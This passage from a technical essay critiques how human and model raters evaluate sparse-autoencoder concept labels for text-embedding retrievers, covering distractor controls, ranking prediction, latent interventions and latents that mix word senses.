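The example shows that a list can contain many wrong labels and still be easy to match to its passage. The error rate of 8 in 21 may not hold in general, because this is a single example with an odd passage, probably included in the paper to illustrate the task's format.

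The raters' background may also matter. Machine learning students may know that automatic labels are often strange and ignore the strange ones, whereas someone using a medical search engine might wonder how a label like "foreclosure" relates to their question.

### Why a few good labels are enough

A short calculation shows how little of the list has to be right. Suppose that a good label is eight times likelier to fit the target than to fit a random passage. The number eight is made up for illustration. Before reading the list, the student gives each of the ten passages the same probability. If $n$ good labels fit the target and none of the distractors, and each label is independent evidence, the probability of the target becomes

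$$P = \frac{8^n}{8^n + 9}.$$

One good label gives the target a probability of 47%, two give 88%, and three give 98%. Labels that fit all candidates equally well don't change these probabilities, however many there are.

Wrong labels matter when several of them suggest the same distractor. In the printed item, "Reston" and "descriptions of places" both suggest San Jose. If each makes San Jose eight times as likely, the probability of the target after three good labels falls from 98% to 88%. A fourth good label brings it back to 98%.

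Real labels aren't fully independent. "Medical treatment lists" adds less information once a student has read "forehead" and "penis size", because all three suggest a text about the body. Students therefore need somewhat more good labels than the formula implies, but still not many, because there are only nine random distractors.

We can also ask how much a student would have to know about the target to reach 94%. Suppose that the student knows a single fact about it, such as its subject, and that a share $s$ of all passages have this in common. The student picks at random among the candidates that match. The expected accuracy is

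$$\frac{1-(1-s)^{10}}{10\,s},$$

which is 94% when $s$ is about 1.3%. So a student who knew only one thing about each target would do as well as the real students did, provided that no more than about one passage in 75 shared it. The average latent is active on only one passage in 768. A single label that accurately described such a latent would give an accuracy of 99%.

The SAE's only input is the embedding, so the students' success still shows that SimLM's embeddings contain recognisable information about most passages, and that the latents and labels convey enough of it to identify the passages. If the labels had all been as vague as "descriptive prose", or mostly wrong in ways that favoured the distractors, the students would have failed much more often.

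But the result is weak evidence that any particular label is right or that the list is complete. If we replace three of six good labels with irrelevant ones, the formula still gives the target 98%. A missing concept is even harder to detect. The students only have to recognise the passage from the concepts listed, so they would have no reason to notice that sunburn is missing.

Two or three good labels are enough partly because there are few candidates. To pick the target out of all 8.8 million passages with 94% confidence, a student would need nine labels of the same strength.

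### Distractors on the same topic

The most obvious improvement is to choose distractors that resemble the target. For the list of medical questions, these could be nine other lists of medical questions. The concept "medical treatment lists" would then be useless because it fits every candidate, but "forehead" might still help.

If similar distractors reduced the strength of a good label from eight to two, three good labels would give the target a probability of only 47%, and it would take nine to reach 98%. Accuracy would then be a much better measure of how specific the labels are and how many are right.

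The retriever can supply such distractors, because the passages closest to the target in embedding space are usually on the same topic. The closest ones may be near-copies of the target, which students couldn't tell apart from it even with a perfect list. It would therefore be best to test distractors at several levels of similarity and see where the students start to fail.

In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) use similar texts in this way, but with a language model instead of people. Each number in their embeddings is the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether a text is about health. They divide 6.8 million texts into clusters and have GPT-4o mini write questions that separate each cluster from the others.

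A language model checks a question by answering it for five texts from the cluster, three from the nearest clusters and two from elsewhere. The question's quality is the share of "yes" answers inside the cluster minus the share outside. For a cluster about volcanoes, "Is the text about geology?" might get five yeses inside the cluster and three from neighbouring clusters about earthquakes and minerals, giving a quality of $5/5 - 3/5 = 0.4$. If all five outside texts were chosen at random, the question would probably score a perfect 1.

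This tests single questions rather than lists. Oda and colleagues also measure interpretability by how many questions a person would have to read, not by how well people understand them. But the same mix of near and distant texts would work for identifying a passage from its concept list.

### Shuffled labels

Another control keeps the scores and the length of the list, but replaces every label with that of another latent chosen at random. Accuracy should then drop to about 10%. If it stays higher, students must be able to identify the passage from something other than the labels. For example, if longer passages tend to have longer lists, a student could use the length of the list as a clue.

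Such a clue could hardly explain an accuracy of 94%, but similar leaks have had large effects in tests with judge models. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a common test for language model latents. The judge reads an explanation of a latent and a text with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens match the explanation. In the stored tests for the small language model GPT-2, the wrong examples had 3.6 marks on average and the right ones had 1.9.

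A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the wrong examples, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models given the explanations reached 0.838. The models' scores are therefore poor evidence that the explanations are good, even if the models never used the marks.

Chen also ran a different test without these clues, in which a judge predicted activations token by token. The average correlation was 0.331 when the judge had the real explanations and 0.013 when it had shuffled ones, so success in this test depended on the explanations. Chen recommends accepting a score as evidence only if it beats the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and if shuffled explanations fail to beat that rule.

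For concept lists, shuffling only some of the labels, say a quarter, half and three quarters, would be more informative. If students still found 94% of the targets with half the labels replaced, the original result would be compatible with half the labels being wrong. A separate test that shuffled the scores among the labels of the same list would show whether students use the scores.

### Keywords instead of concepts

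Neither of these controls shows whether people need concepts for this task. To test this, a second group of students should get keywords from the target passage, chosen with TF-IDF. The lists should be short, because the printed passage has only about 22 different words and 21 keywords would reproduce nearly all of it. Comparing five keywords with the five strongest labels would be fairer.

Students would probably score higher with keywords than with concept lists, because a student who reads "restylane, typhoid, foreskin, forehead, sunburn" only has to find which of the ten passages contains these words. But keywords describe the passage and not its embedding. We can't tell from the word "typhoid" in a text whether SimLM's embedding contains anything about typhoid. Higher scores with keywords would show that people can do the task without learning anything about the embedding, so success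 on it is a poor measure of how well a list explains an embedding.

The comparison between keywords and concept labels would be more interesting if the candidate passages were paraphrases that avoided the original vocabulary. In another of Park and colleagues' examples, a query about the womb and a passage about the uterus share a latent labelled "Uterine anatomy and health significance". The keyword "womb" would not appear in any of the paraphrases, but a label like this would still fit. Students would also have to understand the labels instead of just looking for the same words.

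Bouchacourt and Brison used judge models to compare keywords with written descriptions of single latents. The two tied on CURE, and the descriptions did slightly better on four of the five other collections, by at most 0.021 in correlation. Different judge models agreed somewhat more when they read the descriptions (correlations of 0.49 to 0.83, against 0.42 to 0.71 for keywords). The five clinicians saw only the descriptions, so the study can't show whether people would have done as well with keywords.

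### What other human studies have compared

Neither Park and colleagues nor Bouchacourt and Brison used any of these controls with their human raters. The clinicians' test came closest to using distractors on the same topic, since all its passages were medical. But the researchers chose the negative passages because the latent was inactive on them, not because they resembled the positive ones.

Studies in neighbouring fields have asked people to compare alternatives. *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025) did this with labels for groups of political advertisements. Two annotators saw the same ten advertisements, each with labels from three methods in random order. They chose the best label and rated all three. The study is tiny, but its design can measure both the agreement between annotators and a method's advantage over the others.

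*Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) reports a similar test with image embeddings. Participants saw six concepts for an image, three from the new method, CEDAR, and three from a type of SAE, and ticked all that were relevant. In most cases they ticked at most one of the SAE's concepts. They ticked two or three of CEDAR's much more often than two or three of the SAE's. Because the concepts were mixed together, one good concept couldn't make up for two bad ones from the same method.

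The same approach would work for texts, and a judge model could extend it to more passages than people have time to read. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a model receives a text and a list of labels and decides whether each label applies. The instructions are lenient, because a text that is merely related to a concept also counts. Of the 21 labels for the medical questions, a strict rater would probably accept about five and a lenient one about ten, though both would easily find the passage.

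## Predicting which passage ranks higher

People who ask why a search engine returned a page usually want to know why it ranked above another. A list of concepts can identify a passage without explaining its rank, since the concepts that make the passage recognisable may have nothing to do with the query. Park and colleagues therefore gave students a second task, the ranking simulation, which asked them to predict which of two passages SimLM ranks higher.

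### Six hundred pairs

The queries came from the TREC tracks of 2019 and 2020. Park and colleagues treated a passage as retrieved if SimLM ranked it among the first 1,000. About 77% of the relevant passages meet this condition, so SimLM misses quite a few. The researchers formed three kinds of pairs and drew 100 of each kind at random from each year:

| In the first 1,000 | The other passage | Correct predictions |
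|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Relevant, also in the first 1,000 | 90.3% |
| Relevant | Relevant, below the first 1,000 | 93.8% |
| Irrelevant | Relevant, below the first 1,000 | 92.1% |

As in the other study, six graduate students shared the work. For each pair, a student saw the query, both passages and all three concept lists with IDF-weighted scores. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

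With 200 pairs of each kind, the sampling margin is three to four points, so the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. None of the percentages corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 200, so they may be averages of the students' individual accuracies.

The pairs in the last row are the most informative because SimLM ranks the irrelevant passage higher in all of them. A student who always chose the relevant passage would therefore get every pair wrong. The students chose the irrelevant passage 92% of the time, which suggests that they didn't simply pick the better answer.

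This argument is weaker than it looks. Park and colleagues count every passage not officially marked relevant as irrelevant, including any that the TREC assessors never read, and some of those may be good answers. The relevant passages that SimLM misses may also be unusually worded or only loosely related to the query. A student judging by the texts alone might therefore often correctly choose the retrieved passage.

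The students were also about as accurate as the SAE would allow on random pairs. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.93 between the original and rebuilt rankings means that about 88% of pairs keep their order. The students could do slightly better than this because they could also read the passages, and because the sampled pairs may have been further apart in the ranking than random ones.

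Park and colleagues conclude that the explanations "help human annotators to simulate model predictions more accurately". But they report no condition in which students saw only the texts, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped, or by how much. The lists would add a few points if students scored 88% without them, but more than thirty if students scored 60%.

### The weather in Jamaica

The one item that Park and colleagues print shows how little a student may need the labels. The query is "how is the weather in jamaica". One passage gives April averages for Montego Bay, a Jamaican city, and the other describes Jamaica's rainy season in October. These are the latents in the figure that the query shares with at least one passage:

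| Shared latent | Query | April passage | October passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16018: year-round tropical warm humid climate | 13.24 | 3.65 | 9.29 |
| 22466: Seasonal weather patterns and variability descriptions | 1.61 | Not listed | 3.23 |
| 2806: Geographic and meteorological summaries of places named Kingston | 1.38 | Not listed | 1.49 |

Multiplying the query's and passage's scores for each shared latent and summing the products gives 48 for the April passage and 130 for the October passage. The figure doesn't show which passage ranks higher, but it is probably the October one. Multiplying counts the IDF factor twice, as explained earlier, but any positive weights would favour the October passage because all three latents score higher on it.

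A student could reach this answer without reading any labels. The figure highlights the shared latents, so the student would only need to count the highlighted lines (three against one) or compare the two scores of latent 16018. The item would be just as easy if that latent were labeled "kitchen appliances" on all three lists. A student could also ignore the lists, since the October passage mentions Jamaica twice and the April passage doesn't mention it.

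Labels help when different latents have related meanings. The query's second-strongest latent is "Monthly seasonal weather summaries with temperature and rainfall trends" (5.06). It appears on neither passage's list, but the strongest latent on the April passage is "April average weather statistics and descriptions" (8.61). The directions of these two latents probably overlap, which would raise SimLM's score for the April passage. A reader could suspect this from the labels, but not from matching latent numbers. The October passage has similar latents for August, September and October, so its score would probably rise too.

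The missing comparisons would be easy to add. One group of students could see only the texts. Another could see the lists with shuffled labels, as in the control for passage identification, except that each latent would need the same wrong label on all three lists. A third group could see the correct labels without scores.

Park and colleagues could also test the arithmetic without raters, by computing the sum of products for all 600 pairs and comparing it with SimLM's ranking. If the sums predicted the ranking for about 92% of the pairs, we could learn very little about the labels from the students' success. If the sums predicted only 75%, the students must have used the labels or the texts as well.

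### Explaining a failed search

Search engine developers would probably use concept lists mainly to find out why a search went wrong. Park and colleagues give the example of the query "which pathogen depends on living cells". SimLM ranked a passage on how organisms defend themselves against pathogens near the top. The passage with the answer, that viruses need a living host to replicate, was not in the top 1,000.

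Their explanation involves two latents. The wrong passage shares a latent about the immune system (8442) with the query, which raises its score. The right passage is relevant because it is about viruses that need host cells. It activates a latent for that topic (10944), but the query doesn't, so the latent doesn't raise the passage's score.

This is plausible, but it leaves out latent 11271, "Living as active state or ongoing condition". The query shares that latent with the right passage, and it isn't among the strongest latents printed for the wrong one. Its scores multiply to 15.5, compared with 9.8 for the immune system latent. The method that worked for Jamaica would predict the wrong order here, because the wrong passage's three listed matches with the query add up to 29.4, while two of the right passage's matches alone add up to 34.5.

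Small changes could reverse this result. Counting the IDF factor twice may favour the right passage. If the identically labelled latents 4166 and 8306 are one latent with a misprinted number, the wrong passage gains another 7.8 and scores higher. The list doesn't explain much to a reader who has to know SimLM's ranking before choosing which latents to mention. The students' predictions are a fairer test because they were made without knowing the ranking.

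### Two medical queries

Bouchacourt and Brison present cases that are easier to check, because their SAE itself ranks the passages. They also report how much of each passage's score comes from the four latents they show.

One query is about the impact of kidney stones on quality of life. The first-ranked passage reports that repeated stones worsen quality of life, which answers the query. The sixth-ranked passage is about a different disease, primary hyperparathyroidism, and mentions kidney stones only for a small subgroup of patients. The concepts "quality of life" and "kidney stones" are more active on the first passage, while the broader concept "kidney disease" is more active on the sixth.

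These latents and a fourth, "pandemic impact", make up 77% of the first passage's score and 76% of the second's. Given these percentages and the printed activations, the total scores must be about 0.77 and 0.56, so the four latents account for about four fifths of the gap. The explanation therefore covers most of what decided the order, although "pandemic impact" is a strange label for a latent active on a passage about kidney stones.

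The other query asks which laboratory tests newborns on oral retinoids need, and how often. The SAE ranks a study of acne patients fourth, although it never mentions children. A passage on harlequin ichthyosis, a severe skin disease present from birth, comes 23rd. It recommends testing blood lipids and liver function before treatment, after one month and every three months thereafter. These are the contributions to the two scores:

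| Latent | Acne passage | Ichthyosis passage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| laboratory | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |
| retinoids | 0.150 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| surveillance | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| infant health | 0 | 0.044 | −0.044 |
| All other latents | 0.227 | 0.265 | −0.038 |
| Total score | 0.484 | 0.408 | 0.076 |

The last two rows are calculated from the reported shares, 53% for the acne passage and 35% for the ichthyosis passage, so their last digit is uncertain. The latents left out of the explanation make up almost two thirds of the ichthyosis passage's score and together favour that passage, which can't be seen from the four latents alone. The four latents shown favour the acne passage by 0.114, about one and a half times the actual gap, and the omitted latents cancel a third of that advantage.

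The ichthyosis passage mentions blood tests every three months, which are laboratory monitoring, yet the first and third latents are inactive. Bouchacourt and Brison think this is because the passage contains neither "laboratory" nor "monitoring". A clinician who saw only the labels and the zero activations would wrongly conclude that the passage doesn't cover laboratory monitoring.

Based on these contributions, one possible remedy is to raise the query's activation of "infant health" from 0.40 to about 1.1. Each extra unit of activation adds 0.109 to the ichthyosis passage's score and nothing to the acne passage's, so this would be enough to rank the ichthyosis passage above the acne passage. It would also raise the scores of every other passage about infants, so the right answer might still not come first.

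Another query shows that the same list can explain the SAE's ranking very well without explaining BGE's. For "Is smoking during pregnancy harmful to child and mother?", the original BGE embeddings put no relevant passage in the top five and rank two passages about fathers who smoke third and fourth. The SAE puts two relevant passages in those places instead. A latent about women and mothers adds 0.068 to the score of the SAE's third-place passage and nothing to the scores of the two about fathers. The third-place passage outscores those two by only 0.056 and 0.027, so it would fall below both without this latent.

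Some explanations are less reassuring on collections that the SAE wasn't trained on. For a query about preventing abdominal aortic aneurysms, the second result is an article on preventing Alzheimer's disease. Only one of the four printed latents is active on this article, and it is labelled "venous thromboembolism prevention". The article has nothing to do with blood clots, so the latent probably responds to prevention more generally. A developer could easily spot the mismatch by reading the article, but not from the label alone.

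### Changing a latent and watching the ranking

A rater can judge whether a concept is a plausible reason for a ranking, but that doesn't show how much it influenced the ranking. An intervention tests this directly by changing a latent's activation and running the search again. If $w_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, then changing its activation on the query by $\delta$ and decoding the result changes the rebuilt query from $\hat{q}$ to $\hat{q} + \delta w_i$. The score of a passage $p$ then changes from $\hat{q} \cdot p$ to

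$$\hat{q} \cdot p + \delta\,(w_i \cdot p).$$

Adding nearly any vector to the query would change the rankings, so interventions are informative about labels only if the label predicts which passages move up or down. Interventions also test only the scoring step. Removing a "sleep" latent from an embedding isn't the same as removing every mention of sleep from the text and embedding it again, which could change many other latents.

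### Amplifying latents chosen with the answers

Kang and colleagues tried two kinds of amplification. In one, they increased each query's strongest latent in the documents relevant to that query. In the other, they increased the query's activation on the latent that was strongest in its relevant documents. Both improved the search results at moderate strengths. Amplifying the latent in the documents eventually raised the MRR to a perfect 1.0, but amplifying it too strongly in the query made performance fall again.

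Bouchacourt and Brison object that this setup is closed-loop, because it uses the same relevant documents to choose which latent to amplify and to measure the improvement. They accept that the experiment shows the latents contain information about relevance, but not that it shows anyone could find the right latent without already knowing which documents are relevant.

The objection is right, and the perfect score is even less impressive than the objection suggests. The experiment changes only the relevant documents. If $w$ is the direction of the query's strongest latent, adding $a$ times $w$ to a relevant document adds $a\,(q \cdot w)$ to its score. Because the latent is active on the query, $q \cdot w$ is almost certainly positive. If it is, and scores are dot products, a large enough $a$ will rank the document above all the unchanged ones. Any other direction with a positive dot product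 with $q$ would do the same, whether or not it has a sensible label.

Kang and colleagues also have a test that avoids this problem. They took queries that can be answered from two perspectives and amplified the latent for one of them. "What is the primary focus of a university education?", for example, could be about jobs or about learning. They then counted how many of the top five results fit the chosen perspective:

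| Embedding model | Amplified latent (first keywords) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | employment, salary | 2 | 3 |
| BGE | growth, improvement | 3 | 5 |
| BGE | health, nutrition | 2 | 3 |
| BGE | demographics, migration | 1 | 4 |
| BGE | climate, weather | 2 | 5 |
| BGE | automotive, engineering | 3 | 5 |
| MiniCPM | energy, transformation | 0 | 0 |
| MiniCPM | time, duration | 0 | 5 |
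| MiniCPM | health, vision | 1 | 5 |
| MiniCPM | glasses, eyewear | 2 | 4 |

Across all ten cases, the number of fitting results rose from 16 to 39 out of 50. This is decent evidence that the keywords describe how the latents affect a ranking. The evidence would be stronger if Kang and colleagues had said how they chose the five queries and who decided which results fit. They also don't compare the effect with that of adding a keyword to the query, which most users would try first.

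### Guessing which latent changed

O'Neill and colleagues tested the connection between a latent's label and its effect on search results. They ran 50 literature searches in astronomy and 50 in machine learning, retrieving the ten closest papers for each query. They then set a random active latent of the query to zero and gave a positive value to another that had been inactive. A language model compared the old and new results and tried to pick, from five options, which concept had been given more or less weight.

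For comparison, another language model made the same change by rewriting the query in words. A drastic change is easier to detect, so O'Neill and colleagues compared the two methods when their modified queries were equally similar to the originals. At a cosine similarity of 0.75, the judge was about 20% more accurate with the latents than with the rewritten queries.

This design largely avoids the closed loop, since the researchers chose the latents at random, without using relevant papers. It shows that for good latents, the label describes the change in the results well enough for a model to recognise it. But the researchers used only latents whose labels had already scored above 0.9 in activation prediction, so the result doesn't extend to the many weaker labels.

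Success at increasing a latent is also partly built into the method, because adding the latent's direction to the query brings up papers that lie in that direction, and these will often resemble the papers the labeller used to write the label. Values went up to 5, while the strongest activation among the paper's example abstracts is 0.39, so some of the changes were far outside the normal range. Removing a latent that was already active gives more information about the original ranking. In tests that changed whole groups of related latents instead of single ones, only removal did better than rewriting the query.

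Removing one concept without affecting others is difficult, however. O'Neill and colleagues found that strong changes to a latent often activated related latents too. They tried to correct this by adjusting the other activations until the SAE returned the intended values when it re-encoded the decoded vector. This reduced the error when they activated a latent, but not when they set one to zero.

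### Setting a safety latent to zero

Shin and Kim removed latents to filter out unwanted aspects of a query. Their main example is the query "The updated safety guidelines applied only to heavy machinery operators." The top result was a sentence about safety grounds and equipment maintenance. When they set latent 4940, labelled "Industrial Safety", to zero, that sentence dropped to ninth place and sentences about changed regulations and permits rose, which is the direction of change one would expect from the label.

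The size of the effect is hard to judge. Shin and Kim don't print scores for this example, but in the three others where they do, the first and fifth results differ by less than 0.01 in cosine similarity. Among 3.8 million sentences, a tiny change in score could move one down eight places. They could have checked this by setting another latent with a similar activation, such as one for machinery, to zero and seeing whether the same sentence dropped as far.

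Another example raises a further problem. The query is "The record for the longest jump was broken during the Olympic trials", and the removed latent is "Jumping Activities". Most of the jumping results disappear from the top five, but a sentence about Mike Powell's world record in the long jump stays in fourth place. Its similarity to the query even rises, from 0.8445 to 0.8495.

The remaining latents may also contain information about jumping. The comparison also appears to change two things at once, because the modified search removes a latent and replaces the original query embedding with one rebuilt by the SAE. The rebuilt embedding differs from the original even when no latent is set to zero, and this could account for some of the change in both scores and ranks. To isolate the effect of the removed latent, we would need a search using the rebuilt query with all its latents intact,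 which Shin and Kim do not report.

None of these groups asked human raters to predict or recognise the effect of an intervention. O'Neill and colleagues' test would work well for this with small changes. Raters could see a query, two passages and the label of one active latent, and predict which passage's score would drop more when that latent is set to zero. Without numbers on the lists, they would have to rely on the label. The retriever's scores would determine the correct answer. Including latents with poor labels, and comparing these raters with others given shuffled labels, would show how often a label helps people predict what its latent does.

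## Concepts that respond to unrelated senses of one word

Some latents, which we can call sense-mixing, activate on texts that share a word but not a meaning. This makes them hard to use in a concept list, however well their labels are written. We know from published examples that they exist in text embeddings, but not how common they are, because nobody has counted them.

### What the labels look like

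The concepts that are easiest to spot have labels that describe the mixture. Park and colleagues report the labels "Dual focus on bearded dragons and human beards" and "Polysemous term 'host' across diverse domains" (a polysemous word has several meanings). Shin and Kim's latent for Ajax the football club, ship and Greek hero is another example, although it appears in a table meant to show that the latents are semantically consistent.

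Other labels mix the senses without distinguishing them. Kang and colleagues list the five strongest latents for a document about what divorce lawyers charge, and the fourth is "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". The document mentions issues that couples resolved in and out of court, but not tennis. To make sense of the label, a reader has to notice that "courts" is the only keyword that belongs to both tennis and law. A label from Park and colleagues, "Seasonal identity and feminine name trends", can look like a single odd topic unless the reader remembers that Autumn and Summer are also girls' names.

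A third group of latents seems to respond to the spelling of a word. In the list of medical questions that the students had to recognise, the label about the town of Reston may be due to "restylane", and the label about "-oid" terms to "typhoid". Park and colleagues don't say what activated either latent, so this is an inference from the spelling, but it is plausible because encoders split rare words into pieces, and unrelated words can share a piece. Shin and Kim's latent for "Rosetta" and "Rosemont" is better evidence, because both names occur in the sentences that activate it most. The "restylane" explanation could be tested by replacing the word with the name of another cosmetic filler, embedding the text again, and checking whether the Reston latent is still active.

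### Is the word in the text?

If these latents simply detected words, each would be active only on texts that contain its word. We can check this for the printed examples:

| Label, shortened | Likely word | Text on which the latent is active | Does the text contain the word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied meanings of "fall" | fall | "when does the fall start" | Yes |
| Band, contracts and medicine | cure | List of medical questions | Yes |
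| City name and tropical cyclone | hurricane | Passage on Jamaica in October | Yes |
| Tennis, courts, justices | court | Document on divorce lawyers' fees | Yes |
| Contexts for "Blood" | blood | "which pathogen depends on living cells" | No |
| Places named Kingston | Kingston | "how is the weather in jamaica" | No |
| Seasons and feminine names | autumn | "when does the fall start" | No |
| Polysemous term "host" | host | Passage on immune responses | Not in the printed text |
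| Bearded dragons and human beards | beard | List of medical questions | No |

In about half of the cases, the text doesn't contain the word, so detecting words can't be the whole explanation. Most of these texts are related to one of the word's senses. For example, Kingston is the capital of Jamaica, and an organism that fights off pathogens is their host. An encoder gives related texts similar embeddings, so a latent for places named Kingston may also respond weakly to Jamaica. Its score on the Jamaica query is 1.38, about a tenth of the strongest latent's score.

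The beard label is different because neither of its senses relates to the medical questions. A reader who sees "dual focus" might still try to work out which sense applies.

### When does the fall start?

The query "when does the fall start" shows how a sense-mixing latent can be part of a good explanation. Word matching fails on it. BM25 gives a high score to a passage about the speed of falling objects, which uses "fall" several times. Park and colleagues' search on the latents finds the right passage, which shares latents with these subjects with the query:

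- the various meanings of "fall" (latent 11251)
- seasons and girls' names (3267)
- how temperatures vary in October (4150)
- solstices and equinoxes (16161)
- the start of something important (13523)

The first label leaves the meaning of "fall" open, but the later labels mention October, solstices and equinoxes, which leave little doubt that the query is about the season. Park and colleagues describe this as meaning that is distributed across several latents. A reader has to combine the labels to find the sense, and could not do so from the first label alone.

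They don't report whether latent 11251 is also active on the passage about falling objects. If it is equally active on both passages, it could help explain why both were retrieved, but only the seasonal latents would explain why the correct one ranks higher.

This query is one of 988 for which BM25 doesn't find the right passage in its first thousand results. On these queries, searching with the latents at $k = 128$ has an MRR@10 of 0.143, against 0.185 for SimLM and 0.106 for SPLADE v2, a neural retriever that matches weighted words. If the latents mostly recorded which words a text contains, they should have done much worse. But the set also includes queries whose answers use a different word for the same thing, such as "womb" and "uterus", so these scores don't measure how well the latents separate senses.

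### How one latent can cover several senses

The most likely explanation is that the embedding has a component for the word itself as well as components for the subject. Such a component would help a retriever, because relevant passages often repeat words from the query. Clavié and colleagues successfully used BM25 on token-level latents, which also suggests that retrievers keep word-like information, at least before they combine the token vectors.

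Suppose the three numbers of an embedding stand for the word "fall", seasons and motion. A text that uses "fall" for the season has the embedding $(1, 2, 0)$, a text about falling objects has $(1, 0, 2)$, and a text that only uses "autumn" has $(0, 2, 0)$. An SAE with the latents "fall", "seasons" and "motion" can rebuild all three exactly. An SAE with a separate latent for each sense of "fall" would still need "seasons" and "motion" for texts that don't use the word, so it would have four latents instead of three. The shared latent makes the SAE smaller, but it uses one of the $k$ latents that can be active in every text that contains the word.

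When embeddings have no common component, a latent they share reconstructs them poorly. Suppose the embeddings of the two texts with "fall" were $(0, 2, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2)$. The best shared direction lies halfway between them, $(0, 0.71, 0.71)$, and reconstructs both texts as $(0, 1, 1)$, which loses half of their squared length. With three unrelated senses, as for Ajax, the loss would be two thirds. The Ajax sentences therefore probably have something in common in the embedding, presumably the name. This isn't proof, because trained SAEs often fall short of the best solution, and *Sparse but Wrong* found mixed latents even in artificial data with cleanly separate features.

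### Separating the senses in a word's vector

Researchers used a similar method on word senses long before SAEs became popular. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied older embeddings that give each word a single vector, whatever the context. They argue that the vector of an ambiguous word is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have:

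$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{clothing}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{drawn match}} + \dots$$

For a word with two senses, the theory predicts that each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences. Researchers tested this by making artificial ambiguous words, replacing both words in a random pair with the same new token throughout Wikipedia. With ten pairs, the vectors trained with GloVe, a common type of word embedding, had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted ones. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77.

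They then rebuilt every word vector from at most five of about 2,000 shared directions, much as an SAE's decoder rebuilds a text embedding. The five directions for "spring" lie close to words about the start of a period, car suspension, flowers, streams and warm weather. The last one or two directions for a word are often wrong. For example, one of the directions for "tie" is for opera singers.

The senses of a word separated into different directions because there were far fewer directions than words, so many words had to share each direction. "Trousers", "blouse" and "tie", for example, share the clothing direction. Park and colleagues' SAE has about twelve times as many latents, so some may represent mainly one word. But the comparison is loose, because their SAE reconstructs embeddings of texts rather than words.

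Arora and colleagues also give a formula for choosing a sense $a$ of a word $w$ in a context $c$:

$$p(a \mid c, w) \propto \frac{p(a \mid w)\, p(a \mid c)}{p(a)}.$$

A reader of the concept list for the "fall" query judges which sense is meant by combining how common each sense is with the evidence from the labels. Suppose 40% of uses of "fall" mean the season and 60% mean a drop. If the labels about October and solstices make the season 20 times as likely a subject as usual, and leave the likelihood of drops unchanged, the weights are $0.4 \times 20 = 8$ and 0.6, so the season has a probability of 93%.

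"Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy" describes a test given to both an algorithm and people. It used 200 ambiguous words, with each sense described by eight related words. For "bat", one description includes "nocturnal", "wing" and "cave", and another includes "cricket" and "baseball". The task was to pick a word's true senses from 20 candidates. When the algorithm picked four, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses, about as good a result as that of graduate students who weren't native English speakers. A similar test would suit latents that mix senses. Raters could read a latent's label and choose which of several described senses activate it. They would probably do badly with the label "Varied meanings of 'fall'", because it doesn't list the meanings.

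### A failure, or a correct report about a word?

A latent like the one for Ajax, which responds to a football club, a ship and a hero, may be a failure of the SAE, which is meant to separate concepts. Alternatively, the SAE may have correctly found a word-level feature of the embedding, in which case the mistake is to read the latent's label as the subject of a text.

The difference between the two views matters most when the list is meant to explain a ranking. If SimLM ranks a passage higher partly because it contains the word "fall", a faithful explanation should include this, even if the passage uses the word in the wrong sense. Splitting the latent into two separate concepts would then make the list easier to read but less accurate. On either view, the latent doesn't help someone who only wants to know what a passage is about.

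Testing a latent on four kinds of text would separate the possibilities. For "fall", the predictions are:

| Text | Latent for the word | Latent that merges two meanings | Latent for the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fall" meaning the season | Active | Active | Active |
| "Fall" meaning a drop | Active | Active | Inactive |
| The season, called "autumn" | Inactive | Active | Active |
| A drop, without the word "fall" | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

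The activations on "Blood" and "Kingston" without the words themselves suggest that some real latents fall between the first two columns. The test should therefore compare activation strengths and use many texts of each kind.

A researcher could also test the original embeddings without the SAE. They could train a simple classifier on the embeddings to distinguish texts that use "fall" for the season or for falling objects from similar texts that avoid the word, and then test it on texts about the fall of an empire. If the classifier still worked, the embeddings would contain information about the word that doesn't depend on its sense. If it failed while the latent was active on all three senses, the SAE would probably be responsible for the mixture. No group that trained SAEs on text embeddings reports either test.

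### Why the usual tests miss the problem

A latent for the word "fall" should easily pass the intrusion test, because the random passage almost certainly lacks the word. The judge is right to pick that passage, even if the other nine share no subject.

A better intruder would contain the word "fall" but not activate the latent. If the latent responded only to the season, such passages would be easy to find, and the judge would have to distinguish the senses. A shortage of such passages would reveal that the latent responds to the word in every sense.

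Tests of a label can also fail to reveal that a concept responds to unrelated senses of a word. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) examined SAEs trained on the activations of two language models and found a latent in GPT-2 large that responds to "too" in both "it was too hot" and "me too". Its description mentions only the sense of excess, but the latent still scored 0.727 on the fuzzing test, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The average latent of the same SAE scored 0.230.

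In fuzzing, a judge reads a description and two examples, one real and one in which random tokens replace those that activated the latent most. A judge who knows the latent is about "too" can choose the example that contains the word without considering its meaning.

Levinson also trained SAEs with a method meant to separate such mixtures, and reports the scores of the latents that took over the different uses. The first two words come from GPT-2 large and the others from Gemma 2 9B:

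| Word | Mixed latent | Latents after separation | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| too | 0.727 | 0.681, 0.174 | 0.43 |
| let | 0.641 | 0.646, 0.273, 0.497 | 0.47 |
| cookies | 0.493 | 0.548, 0.345, 0.541 | 0.48 |
| flash | 0.602 | 0.363, 0.725 | 0.54 |

In all four cases, the mixed latent scores higher than the average of its replacements. Levinson expects mixed latents to score poorly, and the average score over all of GPT-2 large's latents did rise with the new method, from 0.230 to 0.248. But anyone using fuzzing to choose between the two versions of "too" would choose the mixed one.

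### A test built on word senses

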